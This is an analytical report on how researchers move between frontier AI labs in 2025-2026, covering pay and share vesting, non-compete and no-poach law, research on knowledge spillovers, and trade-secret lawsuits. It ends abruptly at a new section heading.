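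In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined the Anthropic team that works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a training run. In June DeepMind lost two of its best-known people within 48 hours (Fortune, 2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the Gemini models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced on 19 June that he was joining Anthropic (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Two more AlphaFold researchers followed him, Jonas Adler, who had become important to Gemini's coding, and Alexander Pritzel, who had become important to its training. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, replied that Google still had the deepest research bench of any AI lab. That may be true, since a lab can lose several leaders while its research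 staff grows.

In August four senior people left Google to start a company called Discovery Loop. They were Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had spent 27 years at Google, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The same afternoon, Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Another long-serving researcher, David Silver, had left earlier in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round (Love, Ghaffary and colleagues, *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*).

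Two prominent moves between labs since September were by a product head and a strategy chief, rather than researchers in the usual sense. Cat Wu, who ran product for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, left on 30 October and joined OpenAI within days, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). Two engineers on the same product had announced their departures about a week earlier, one of them to take a break before starting something new. In mid-November Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, joined Anthropic after about eight months in the job, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 核心高管再出走，首席战略官跳槽 Anthropic*. Other moves this autumn may have drawn less attention.

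### Gaps in the public record

Zeki's statistics may include few of the famous moves, because Zeki left out managers and executives. Shazeer and Jumper, whose departures most worried Google's investors, were both vice presidents there, so they may be missing from the data, depending on how Zeki classified such people.

Lists of announced moves have the opposite weakness, because they include almost only well-known people. Two automated surveys of press reports, both from the search company Keenable, show how much such lists depend on what the compiler includes. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* found only six moves to OpenAI from January 2025 to late August 2026, two of them by Zoph and Metz. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* covered nearly the same period and counted five moves to OpenAI from Meta alone. Across all the labs it found 68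 direct moves, with 29 people joining Meta and 18 leaving it. Even that total is small compared with the workforce. If only 5% of the people in Zeki's study left their jobs in a year, about 1,000 would leave. Many of them would be junior researchers whose moves go unreported, and an unknown number would go to employers other than AI labs.

Some people also move without announcing it. Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 and had not updated their public profiles by August of that year, TechRepublic found. A count based on LinkedIn would still have included them at Anthropic, slightly overstating its retention. Denny Zhou, a leading researcher on reasoning models, also went from Google to Meta with little publicity. A researcher with a non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from joining a rival for a set time, may not appear at the new lab until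 months after leaving the old one.

Surveys of direct moves between labs can also miss people who leave to found companies. Such a survey would leave out the four people who left DeepMind to found Discovery Loop, at least until their company counts as a lab. Their departures may matter more to DeepMind than dozens of ordinary ones.

Researchers who stay are the hardest to count, because staying doesn't make the news. One way to include them is to check where everyone who signed an important paper works now. The AlphaFold2 paper, published in 2021, named 29 authors, and Zeki found that 13 of them had left DeepMind. Over five years, that is a loss of about 11% a year, the same as SignalFire's figure for Anthropic. Meta lost a much larger share of the team behind Llama, its first major open-weight language model. By August 2025, only three of the 14 people who signed the 2023 Llama paper still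 worked there, so the group lost nearly half its remaining members each year.

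## How labs bid for researchers and try to keep them

In the summer of 2025, after most of the Llama authors had left, Meta began offering researchers at other labs as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Paying one person that much can make business sense, but the case for it depends on numbers that no lab can measure well.

### What one researcher is worth

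The most a lab can sensibly offer is the profit it expects the person to add, plus the profit it would expect to lose if a rival had that person instead:

highest sensible offer = expected gain from having the person + expected loss if a rival had them

Suppose a lab has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. This is close to the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. If one researcher's work lets the lab release a better model a week earlier, and the model raises that week's revenue by 5%, the earlier release is worth about $65 million. If the same researcher could have helped a rival take 2% of a week's revenue from the lab, hiring them also avoids a loss of about $26 million, and the most the lab could justify paying rises to about $91 million.

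This calculation counts revenue as profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 11%, and at that rate $65 million of revenue leaves about $7 million in profit. The true figure is probably higher, because extra sales require more inference but no extra research. The calculation also assumes the researcher is certain to save the week. If the chance is only one in four, the expected gain falls by three-quarters. The gain may also be smaller because someone else might have found the same improvement, or because a lab short of chips may be unable to serve the new demand. The lab's costs may rise too if colleagues hear of the offer and ask for more money.

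The figure also leaves out factors that would raise it. A better model usually sells for longer than a week, and a new training method can improve several later models. A good researcher may also stop a lab from wasting a large run. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese market, puts the compute cost of one full experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million (about $14 million). A recruiter quoted in the article thinks only about 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining effort.

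*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* offers the looser justification that a company spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres can afford to spend a small percentage of that on salaries. Ten packages of $75 million a year would cost $750 million, less than 4% of a $20 billion hardware budget. That could still be a waste, because the ten people would have to make the hardware about 4% more productive to cover their cost.

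A lab only has to beat the next-best offer for a researcher, so the price it pays depends on the other bidders. Because nobody can measure a researcher's value precisely, the winning lab is often the one that overestimated it most.

### Salaries, shares and vesting

In August 2026 Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026). By November the range was $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

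Shares often add much more. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, and totaled about 46% of the company's revenue (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That average covers all staff, so it is a poor guide to what researchers earn. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year.

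Outsiders have only a rough idea of what the highest-paid researchers earn. In China, ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the best annual packages at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), while 华尔街见闻 reports that a few people at each company receive more than 100 million yuan.

Employees' shares usually vest, which means that employees earn them in instalments by staying at the company. The typical start-up schedule runs for four years, and no shares vest until the end of the first year (the "cliff"), according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*.

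Anthropic granted its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, 14 million options in 2024, according to its prospectus as described in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each option is a right to buy one share for $1.30. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. At the $83 a share that Anthropic set for its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, each month's instalment is worth about $24 million on paper, before tax. A smaller grant on the same schedule gives a researcher the same kind of reason to stay. A rival has to make up for the instalments that a recruit leaves behind. Meta's offers in 2025, for example, included compensation for lost shares.

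In December 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring new employees to work for six months before any of their shares vested (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). The stated aim was to let them take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. xAI had shortened its own waiting period a few months earlier (HR Grapevine, 2025). Removing the waiting period helps a lab recruit, but it also makes it a little easier for new employees to leave.

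Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Most require four years' service, and none could vest until the registration for the IPO took effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Anthropic had therefore recorded no expense for these units by June 2026, so its reported share-based pay of $2.2 billion for the first half of the year understates what it had promised its staff.

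### Retention grants and share sales

A retention grant is extra pay for someone who already works at the lab. OpenAI has given bonuses of up to $1.5 million. According to Nolan, it reportedly offered researchers bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in additional shares to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence.

A private company can also arrange for employees to sell some of their shares, so that they don't have to leave for a richer employer to get cash. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A much larger sale in April 2026 paid about $4.66 billion to current and former employees and other selected shareholders, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's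 Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

Those who sold shares in April received less than a third of the IPO price. The table shows how quickly the share price had risen. The average price for the earliest options comes from The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

| Anthropic shares | Price | IPO price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
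| Options granted up to 2023 (average) | $0.52 | 160 |
| Rao's options, 2024 | $1.30 | 64 |
| Options granted to the chief executive, June 2025 | $2.38 | 35 |
| Share value at the end of 2025 | $17.66 | 4.7 |
| Share sale, April 2026 | $25.91 | 3.2 |

So shares in a private company can end up worth far more than a rival's cash offer, but only for people who join early enough. A recruit who joins after the company goes public gets shares at the market price, and those are unlikely to rise 35-fold.

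Shares also stop giving researchers a reason to stay once they vest. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, about $73 billion of it on options that had already vested. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and later testified that he owned a stake worth about $7 billion, according to tportal's *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela*.

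Anthropic has limited how fast its staff can sell their shares. They may sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. After that, most staff must set the amount, price and date of each sale in advance, often with a 60-day wait, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The company's main aim is to prevent insider trading, so any effect on retention is probably a side benefit.

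Besides pay, a lab can promise a recruit chips or a free choice of research problems. Labs do not publish how they divide chips between teams, so outsiders can rarely check whether they keep such promises. Anthropic also gives its staff a small say in how it is run. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on a few matters but no economic rights.

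### Meta's offers and the responses

Meta's offers in 2025 stood out for their size and because much of the money was in cash or in shares that recruits could soon sell. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines Lab turned down a package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion. He joined Meta a few months later, on terms that may have been quite different. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, received a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and that Apple declined to make a counter-offer.

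Both men did move, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that Meta approached their staff. The pay figures are less certain. tportal cautions that some are disputed and that companies never confirmed others. Anthropic's share terms are more certain because they come from a securities filing, where false statements can bring legal penalties.

OpenAI responded to Meta's offers by paying its staff more to stay. Elon Musk called the offers "insane", promised faster growth in the value of xAI's shares, and hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta.

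Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. TechRepublic quotes him arguing that an employee should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg happened to pick them. Refusing can also save money, because a lab that matched one offer of $75 million a year and then paid the same to 99 equally good colleagues would spend $7.5 billion a year. Meta could pay its recruits large sums without deciding what everyone at Anthropic should earn, though it presumably had to explain the difference to its own researchers.

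### Why newer labs struggle to match the offers

Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025, then the largest first funding round in Silicon Valley's history. One $300 million pay package would have used up about 15% of that round. Kahn and Goldman explain that such labs can't afford cash packages in the high six or seven figures for many employees, even after raising enormous sums.

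Google and Meta have given researchers shares that they could sometimes sell within months. Newer labs can offer shares that may one day be worth billions, but researchers take on more risk and wait longer to sell them. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both talking about going public within a year or two, and Anthropic set its IPO price only ten months later.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with employees at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures from the company had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher suggested that OpenAI also saw a chance to damage a competitor's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. This is one anonymous person's guess, but it fits the idea that a lab gains by keeping someone from a rival.

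One advantage of a new lab is that it has few customers to serve, so it can use nearly all its chips for research. But it may have trouble getting enough chips, because the established labs buy so many that Nvidia gives them priority.

Most start-ups are even further from matching the labs' pay. According to Walker, the average start-up employee hired in 2025 received half as many shares as one hired in 2022. Pay for AI engineers rose by more than 30% in one year.

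### Hiring a team without buying the company

A large company that wants a whole team can hire its members and pay to license their start-up's technology. The licence fee gives the start-up's investors a return. Because the start-up remains a separate company, the hiring company avoids the liabilities of ownership and is less likely to need advance approval from competition authorities.

Google made a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, paying a reported $2.7 billion and receiving non-exclusive rights to its technology, according to Quartz (2026). The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. Character.AI kept its chatbots but stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones such as Llama, according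 to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

Google paid about $84 million for each of the 32 people who moved, if the licence itself was worth nothing to it. The money was spread very unevenly. Shazeer owned an estimated 30 to 40% of the company, and the deal reportedly earned him between $750 million and $1 billion, according to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*.

Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, after 22 months at Google. Google still had the licence and his work on Gemini, so the deal may have been worth the money. But a payment for someone's shares in a start-up rewards past work, and gives that person no reason to stay with the new employer unless part of the money depends on staying.

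### Non-compete clauses and no-poach agreements

California courts will not enforce non-compete clauses in employment contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters there, so their researchers can resign and start work at a rival almost immediately. A former employer can still sue over stolen trade secrets.

The rules are different in Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. According to Mondaq's *Non-Compete Clauses In The UK*, English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable and no broader than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. Former DeepMind employees told Business Insider that people working on Gemini often had six-month non-competes and senior researchers had year-long ones, according to TechSpot. Some spend that time on "garden leave", with full pay but no work.

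A researcher on garden leave is still paid but may lose the job offer. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes one former employee asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" A rival that must wait a year will usually bid less, so the noncompete clause also lets DeepMind keep people for less money.

British governments have considered reforming non-compete clauses since 2016 without passing a law. In 2023 the Conservative government promised to limit them to three months, but it lost power before introducing the legislation, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). The Labour government published new options in November 2025. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation so that the clauses would no longer keep start-ups from hiring.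 The Budget later that month added little detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

The effect on DeepMind researchers depends on which option the government chooses. The Competition and Markets Authority's *CMA response to working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses* supports a ban for people who earn less than a set salary and a time limit for everyone else. One suggested threshold is £125,140, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025). Senior DeepMind researchers probably earn more than that, so only the time limit would help them. A three-month limit would shorten the reported DeepMind clauses, which last six or twelve months. But an employer could respond by lengthening notice periods and putting people on garden leave before their contracts end. Herbert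 Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests the government may also limit notice periods.

Labs could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to recruit from each other, but such agreements are generally illegal in the United States. In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises between pairs of them not to approach each other's employees. The department argued that the promises restricted competition for workers just as an agreement to divide up customers restricts competition for sales. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a five-year ban on such promises.

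A company may legally decide on its own to stay out of a bidding war, as Amodei did. If he and Sam Altman had agreed not to match Meta's offers, they would probably have broken the law. Two companies may sometimes restrict hiring from each other, but the restriction has to be narrow and necessary to a genuine joint project.

### Whether pay is the main motive

Researchers often give reasons other than pay for joining or leaving a lab. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Amodei said some Anthropic employees would not talk to Zuckerberg, and that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission". Anthropic's employees also praise its intellectual debate and the freedom it gives researchers, according to the SignalFire report that Nolan describes.

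Management seems to matter too, though the evidence is thinner. The former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that some employees at Thinking Machines Lab were frustrated by its unclear product plans, but the problem had eased by the time of the departures.

Most of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer. A chief executive wants staff to seem loyal, and a researcher who changes jobs would rather cite a mission than a bonus. Anthropic's high retention does not settle the matter either, because staying was extremely lucrative. Amodei's options from June 2025 had an accounting value of about $4 million when granted and were worth about $80 million at the IPO price. Employees who turned Meta down that summer could not have known the IPO price, but they may well have expected their shares to rise.

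In Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that mission and culture matter more when the pay gap is not enormous. He added that people want to work for whichever lab has the best model at the time. These are his judgements, but they suggest that a lab with an attractive mission can pay less than its rivals, up to a point. A researcher who would give up $10 million a year to work at Anthropic would still leave if Meta offered $50 million more.

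Anthropic is worried enough about candidates' financial motives to ask them how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, Fore reports. Candidates can easily give the answer they think the company wants, so Anthropic's stock market listing should provide a better test. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders will hold at least $100 million in Anthropic shares. If many of them stay after vesting and selling most of their shares, they are probably staying for reasons other than pay.

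## How knowledge spreads from one lab to another

A researcher who moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic has to leave Gemini's code behind but still remembers which ideas the team tried and gave up. Much of this knowledge is unwritten.

### What a researcher can take along

Failed experiments may be the most valuable thing a recruit remembers, because labs rarely publish them. Suppose ten ideas for improving a model look equally good, but only one works at large scale, and each trial costs $5 million and takes two weeks. A lab that tries the ideas one after another in random order will need 5.5 trials on average to find the one that works, at a cost of $27.5 million. If a recruit has already seen the results at another lab, the new lab needs only one trial. This saves $22.5 million and nine weeks on average, and nine weeks is longer than the median lead at the frontier.

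Large training runs also go wrong in ways that take experience to recognise. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data, should fall steadily, but sometimes it suddenly jumps. Engineers can wait for it to recover, or go back to a saved copy of the model and skip the data that came just before the jump. Waiting too long wastes computing time on thousands of chips, and so does restarting a run that would have recovered by itself. Someone who has been through this several times will usually decide faster.

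A recruit also knows which methods the old lab considers most promising. If a rival has moved half its experiments to one method, that is a good reason to try the method, even if the recruit never worked on it. This knowledge is hardly tacit, since a recruit can pass it on in one sentence, but an employer can't easily stop anyone from sharing it.

Some know-how is of little use at another lab. A fix that Google found for its own chips may not help on Nvidia's, and a recipe tuned to one lab's data may fail on another's. Know-how also goes out of date, so a year of garden leave greatly protects the old employer.

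Source code, model weights and internal documents belong to the employer, and taking them can be a crime. A secret can stay protected even after someone has memorised it. But employees may use their general skill and experience wherever they go, and it is much easier to prove that someone copied a file than that they remembered something.

### What studies of hiring have found

Economists call this "learning by hiring". The classic studies of it used patent citations, which roughly show who learned from whom because each patent cites earlier inventions. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, traced citations to important semiconductor patents. They found that in some regions, especially Silicon Valley, knowledge tended to stay local, and engineers helped to spread it by moving between nearby companies.

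Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who had left American companies for foreign ones. The new employer learned more when the engineer's expertise was far from its own, when the engineer worked outside its core business, and when the company relied less on its own earlier inventions. If the same holds for AI, leading labs that hire each other's language-model researchers should learn less per recruit than a lab that hires to enter a new field, as Anthropic may be doing with the AlphaFold researchers.

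Two recent papers apply the idea to AI workers. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, searched about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related words in job titles and descriptions. They then traced the moves of AI workers from nearly 16,000 employers to 2,189 listed companies. For each hiring company they calculated an "AI pool":

AI pool = sum over source firms of (share of AI recruits from that firm × share of that firm's staff who work on AI)

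Suppose a company takes three-quarters of its AI recruits from a firm where 4% of staff work on AI, and the rest from a firm where 0.4% do. Its AI pool is the average of those shares weighted by recruits, or 3.1% (0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 0.4%). Wang and colleagues found that companies with larger pools sold slightly more, given the same materials, capital and labour. Doubling the pool was associated with roughly 0.35% more sales (a coefficient of about 0.005). But AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, and relative to their numbers the effect was two to three times as large as earlier studies had found for ordinary IT staff.

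The gain depended on where the recruits came from. Once the analysis accounted for how flat the source firm's hierarchy was, or how much it used prototypes and controlled experiments, the AI pool no longer had a clear effect. Hiring from firms without these traits brought little or no benefit. Recruits from flat, experimental firms had held broader jobs and got larger pay rises when they moved, which fits the idea that they brought more with them.

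The measure of flatness is questionable. Wang and colleagues divide a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, and recognise at most 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. The measure may therefore mostly pick out large firms. When the calculation included both traits, only flatness still had a clear effect, so much of the result depends on the weaker measure. Good companies may also choose better places to hire from. To allow for this, the study used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete clauses, and the effects pointed in the same direction.

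Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, asked whether a company's place in the network of worker moves between companies matters as well as its number of AI workers. They used job records from 2010 to 2022 for listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They scored each company with PageRank, which gives a high score to companies that receive workers from other high-scoring companies.

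The share of moving AI workers who went to the top tenth of companies rose from 56% in 2010 to 73% in 2022. But in the United States about 27% of the central group's members dropped out each year, compared with about 10% in the network for other workers. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's network score was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly the market value of its shares plus its net debt) the following year, after allowing for the size of its AI workforce. The link with earnings was weaker. Li and colleagues accept that a company with improving prospects may attract both researchers and investors, in which case the researchers need not have brought any useful knowledge.

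Neither paper can settle what happens between frontier labs. Both measure the results of hiring only for listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout. Li and colleagues count subsidiaries as part of their parent, so their results don't separate Google DeepMind from the rest of Alphabet. The data end in 2022 and 2023, before most of the labs' best-known hires. Both studies measure outcomes such as sales and market value, so neither would show whether a lab had used a recruit's knowledge to gain two months on a rival.

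### Other ways to catch up

The oldest route is the published paper. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and every rival could use it. A paper reaches everyone at once, but it usually leaves out failed attempts and many practical details.

When a lab releases a model's weights, rivals can study the model's structure, run experiments on it and train it further. But the weights don't include the training data or a record of how the developer chose it, so a lab that wants to build a better model from scratch still has a lot to work out.

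A lab can also train on a competitor's outputs, which is known as distillation. It sends the other model many questions and uses the answers as training examples for its own model. This can transfer a skill even when the weights are secret and the first lab hasn't explained how it produced the skill. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing it. A model that learns only by copying tends to stay behind the original, so distillation is a better explanation for how a follower gets close than for how it takes the lead.

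Suppliers see several labs' plans. A cloud company knows how much compute each customer has reserved, and a data contractor knows what kind of examples each customer is buying. In the clearest public dispute, which concerns devices, OpenAI alleged in November 2026 that Apple had demanded that suppliers disclose their OpenAI projects and name the employees working on them, according to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026).

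Labs also discover the same things independently, and they do so faster once they know that something works. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length, but OpenAI kept the method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also used outputs from OpenAI's models, so the discovery may not have been fully independent.

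### How much staff moves can explain

If a lab was ahead because of secret methods, its rivals could catch up quickly by hiring people who knew them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such methods matter. They compared the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed differences in score to training compute, release date, company and the individual model's own peculiarities. They used release date as a proxy for methods the whole field had learned, and company as a proxy for methods a lab kept to itself.

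Which company built a model accounted for 14% to 34% of the differences in performance, depending on which models were included. Compute mattered much more for the very best models. It accounted for 77% of the top model's performance in the first part of the period and 88% in the last, by which time the compute used for the top model had grown almost 5,000-fold. These shares are a poor guide when comparing two labs with similar numbers of chips in the same month, because their methods may well determine which is ahead.

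Even after allowing for company and date, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of their compute as models near the bottom. Some of this gap reflects specialisation, but it also suggests that companies can't reliably repeat their own best results. A single recruit will probably find it even harder to repeat those results at another lab.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra compute a lab needs when its methods are out of date. Shared progress made models 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of the period, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. At that rate, a lab whose methods were four months old would need about 1.5 times as much compute to get the same score (7.5^(4/20) ≈ 1.5). Google or Meta could buy the extra compute without hiring anyone. A lab that is short of chips can't, so it has more to gain from a recruit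 who knows a better method. Progress may be faster now, in which case a four-month delay would require even more compute.

Timing also limits what a recruit can do. Someone who joins in January might influence a training run that starts in March, and customers might get the model in the summer. Recent hires can hardly explain why the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on the same day in February 2026 were nearly equal. Older moves probably matter more. Anthropic's founders had years of experience from OpenAI when they started the company in 2021, and the two companies have had much of their basic knowledge in common ever since.

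Chinese developers appear to recruit mostly in China, yet their best models trail the American ones by only some months. Papers, open weights, distillation and their own research must explain most of why the gap is so small. Staff moves probably save a lab weeks or a few months on particular problems and may decide the order among the leaders, but the labs would be fairly close without them. Nobody has directly measured the effect of staff moves, which would require knowing what each recruit told the new employer, and labs have good reason to keep that secret.

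### Suing over trade secrets

Companies are turning to trade-secret suits because other laws give AI technology little protection, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. xAI, now SpaceXAI, filed the best-known cases. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. It alleged that Li accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares, then copied confidential documents to a personal system three days before resigning, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025).

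On 2 September the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its offer. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, says that the FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and that Li learned he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

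xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself. It sued in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but nothing that OpenAI had done. She dismissed a revised version in June and did not allow another, calling further attempts "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In July xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

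In the June ruling, Lin held that asking a new recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). California also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets employers elsewhere argue that a former employee will inevitably use their secrets in a similar job. So a California lab can stop a former employee from keeping its files, but it is unlikely to be able to stop a rival from benefiting from that person's experience.

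Even a lab with evidence of copying would struggle to prove that a rival had used the material. Beck Reed Riden contrasts AI models with a stolen customer list, whose owner soon notices the rival calling its customers. In a 2019 case over self-driving cars, a court accepted that a new company had developed its technology implausibly fast, because it demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a key employee left the older firm. That argument is weak against a frontier lab, which improves its models every few months anyway. xAI's early success against Li also hurt its case against OpenAI, since he never started work there and so could hardly have used any xAI material.

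Lawsuits can still discourage people from leaving. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over alleged theft of hardware secrets, and OpenAI countersued in November, accusing a former employee of taking documents back to Apple. About 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI, and OpenAI says Apple wants to intimidate others out of following them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Engineers who have seen the FBI search a colleague's home may well hesitate to change jobs, even if they have done nothing wrong.

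### What secrecy costs a lab

A lab can also limit what its own people know. xAI told the court that it gave only a small group access to Grok's code and its data-centre designs, and that it monitored unusual downloads. This reduces what any one person can take away, but researchers who can't see each other's results will repeat each other's failures. If Wang and colleagues are right that people with broad experience are the most useful recruits, a lab that keeps its researchers in narrow jobs makes them less useful to itself as well as to its rivals.

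Knowledge could also leak through outside evaluators. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data and staff so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

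KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the redactions also kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. His argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares. It implies that some of Anthropic's most useful knowledge is not tacit, because a rival could learn it by reading a report.

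By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of its researchers' papers and a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers that it considered strategically sensitive, according to Nolan, citing the Financial Times. The embargo is much longer than the median lead at the frontier, which is about seven weeks, so the closest rivals may have the method, or a better one, before the paper appears. The researchers can also lose credit if somebody else publishes first.

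The chance to publish had been one of DeepMind's main attractions. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that the lab's balance of arrivals and departures worsened as the publication rules tightened. The timing alone doesn't show that the rules were the cause, and current and former staff also blamed rivals' pay, low morale and the shift towards commercial work on Gemini. A quarter of those who left went to Anthropic, which also keeps its most valuable methods secret, and this suggests that publication wasn't the main reason for leaving.

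The wish to publish is a better explanation for why some researchers started their own companies. Hurd said that the more research-minded people began looking elsewhere, and that an unusually large number started companies and took friends with them. An embargo delays one paper by six months, but if the author leaves because of it, their next employer can ask about everything the paper left out.

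## Whether closeness between labs causes researchers to move

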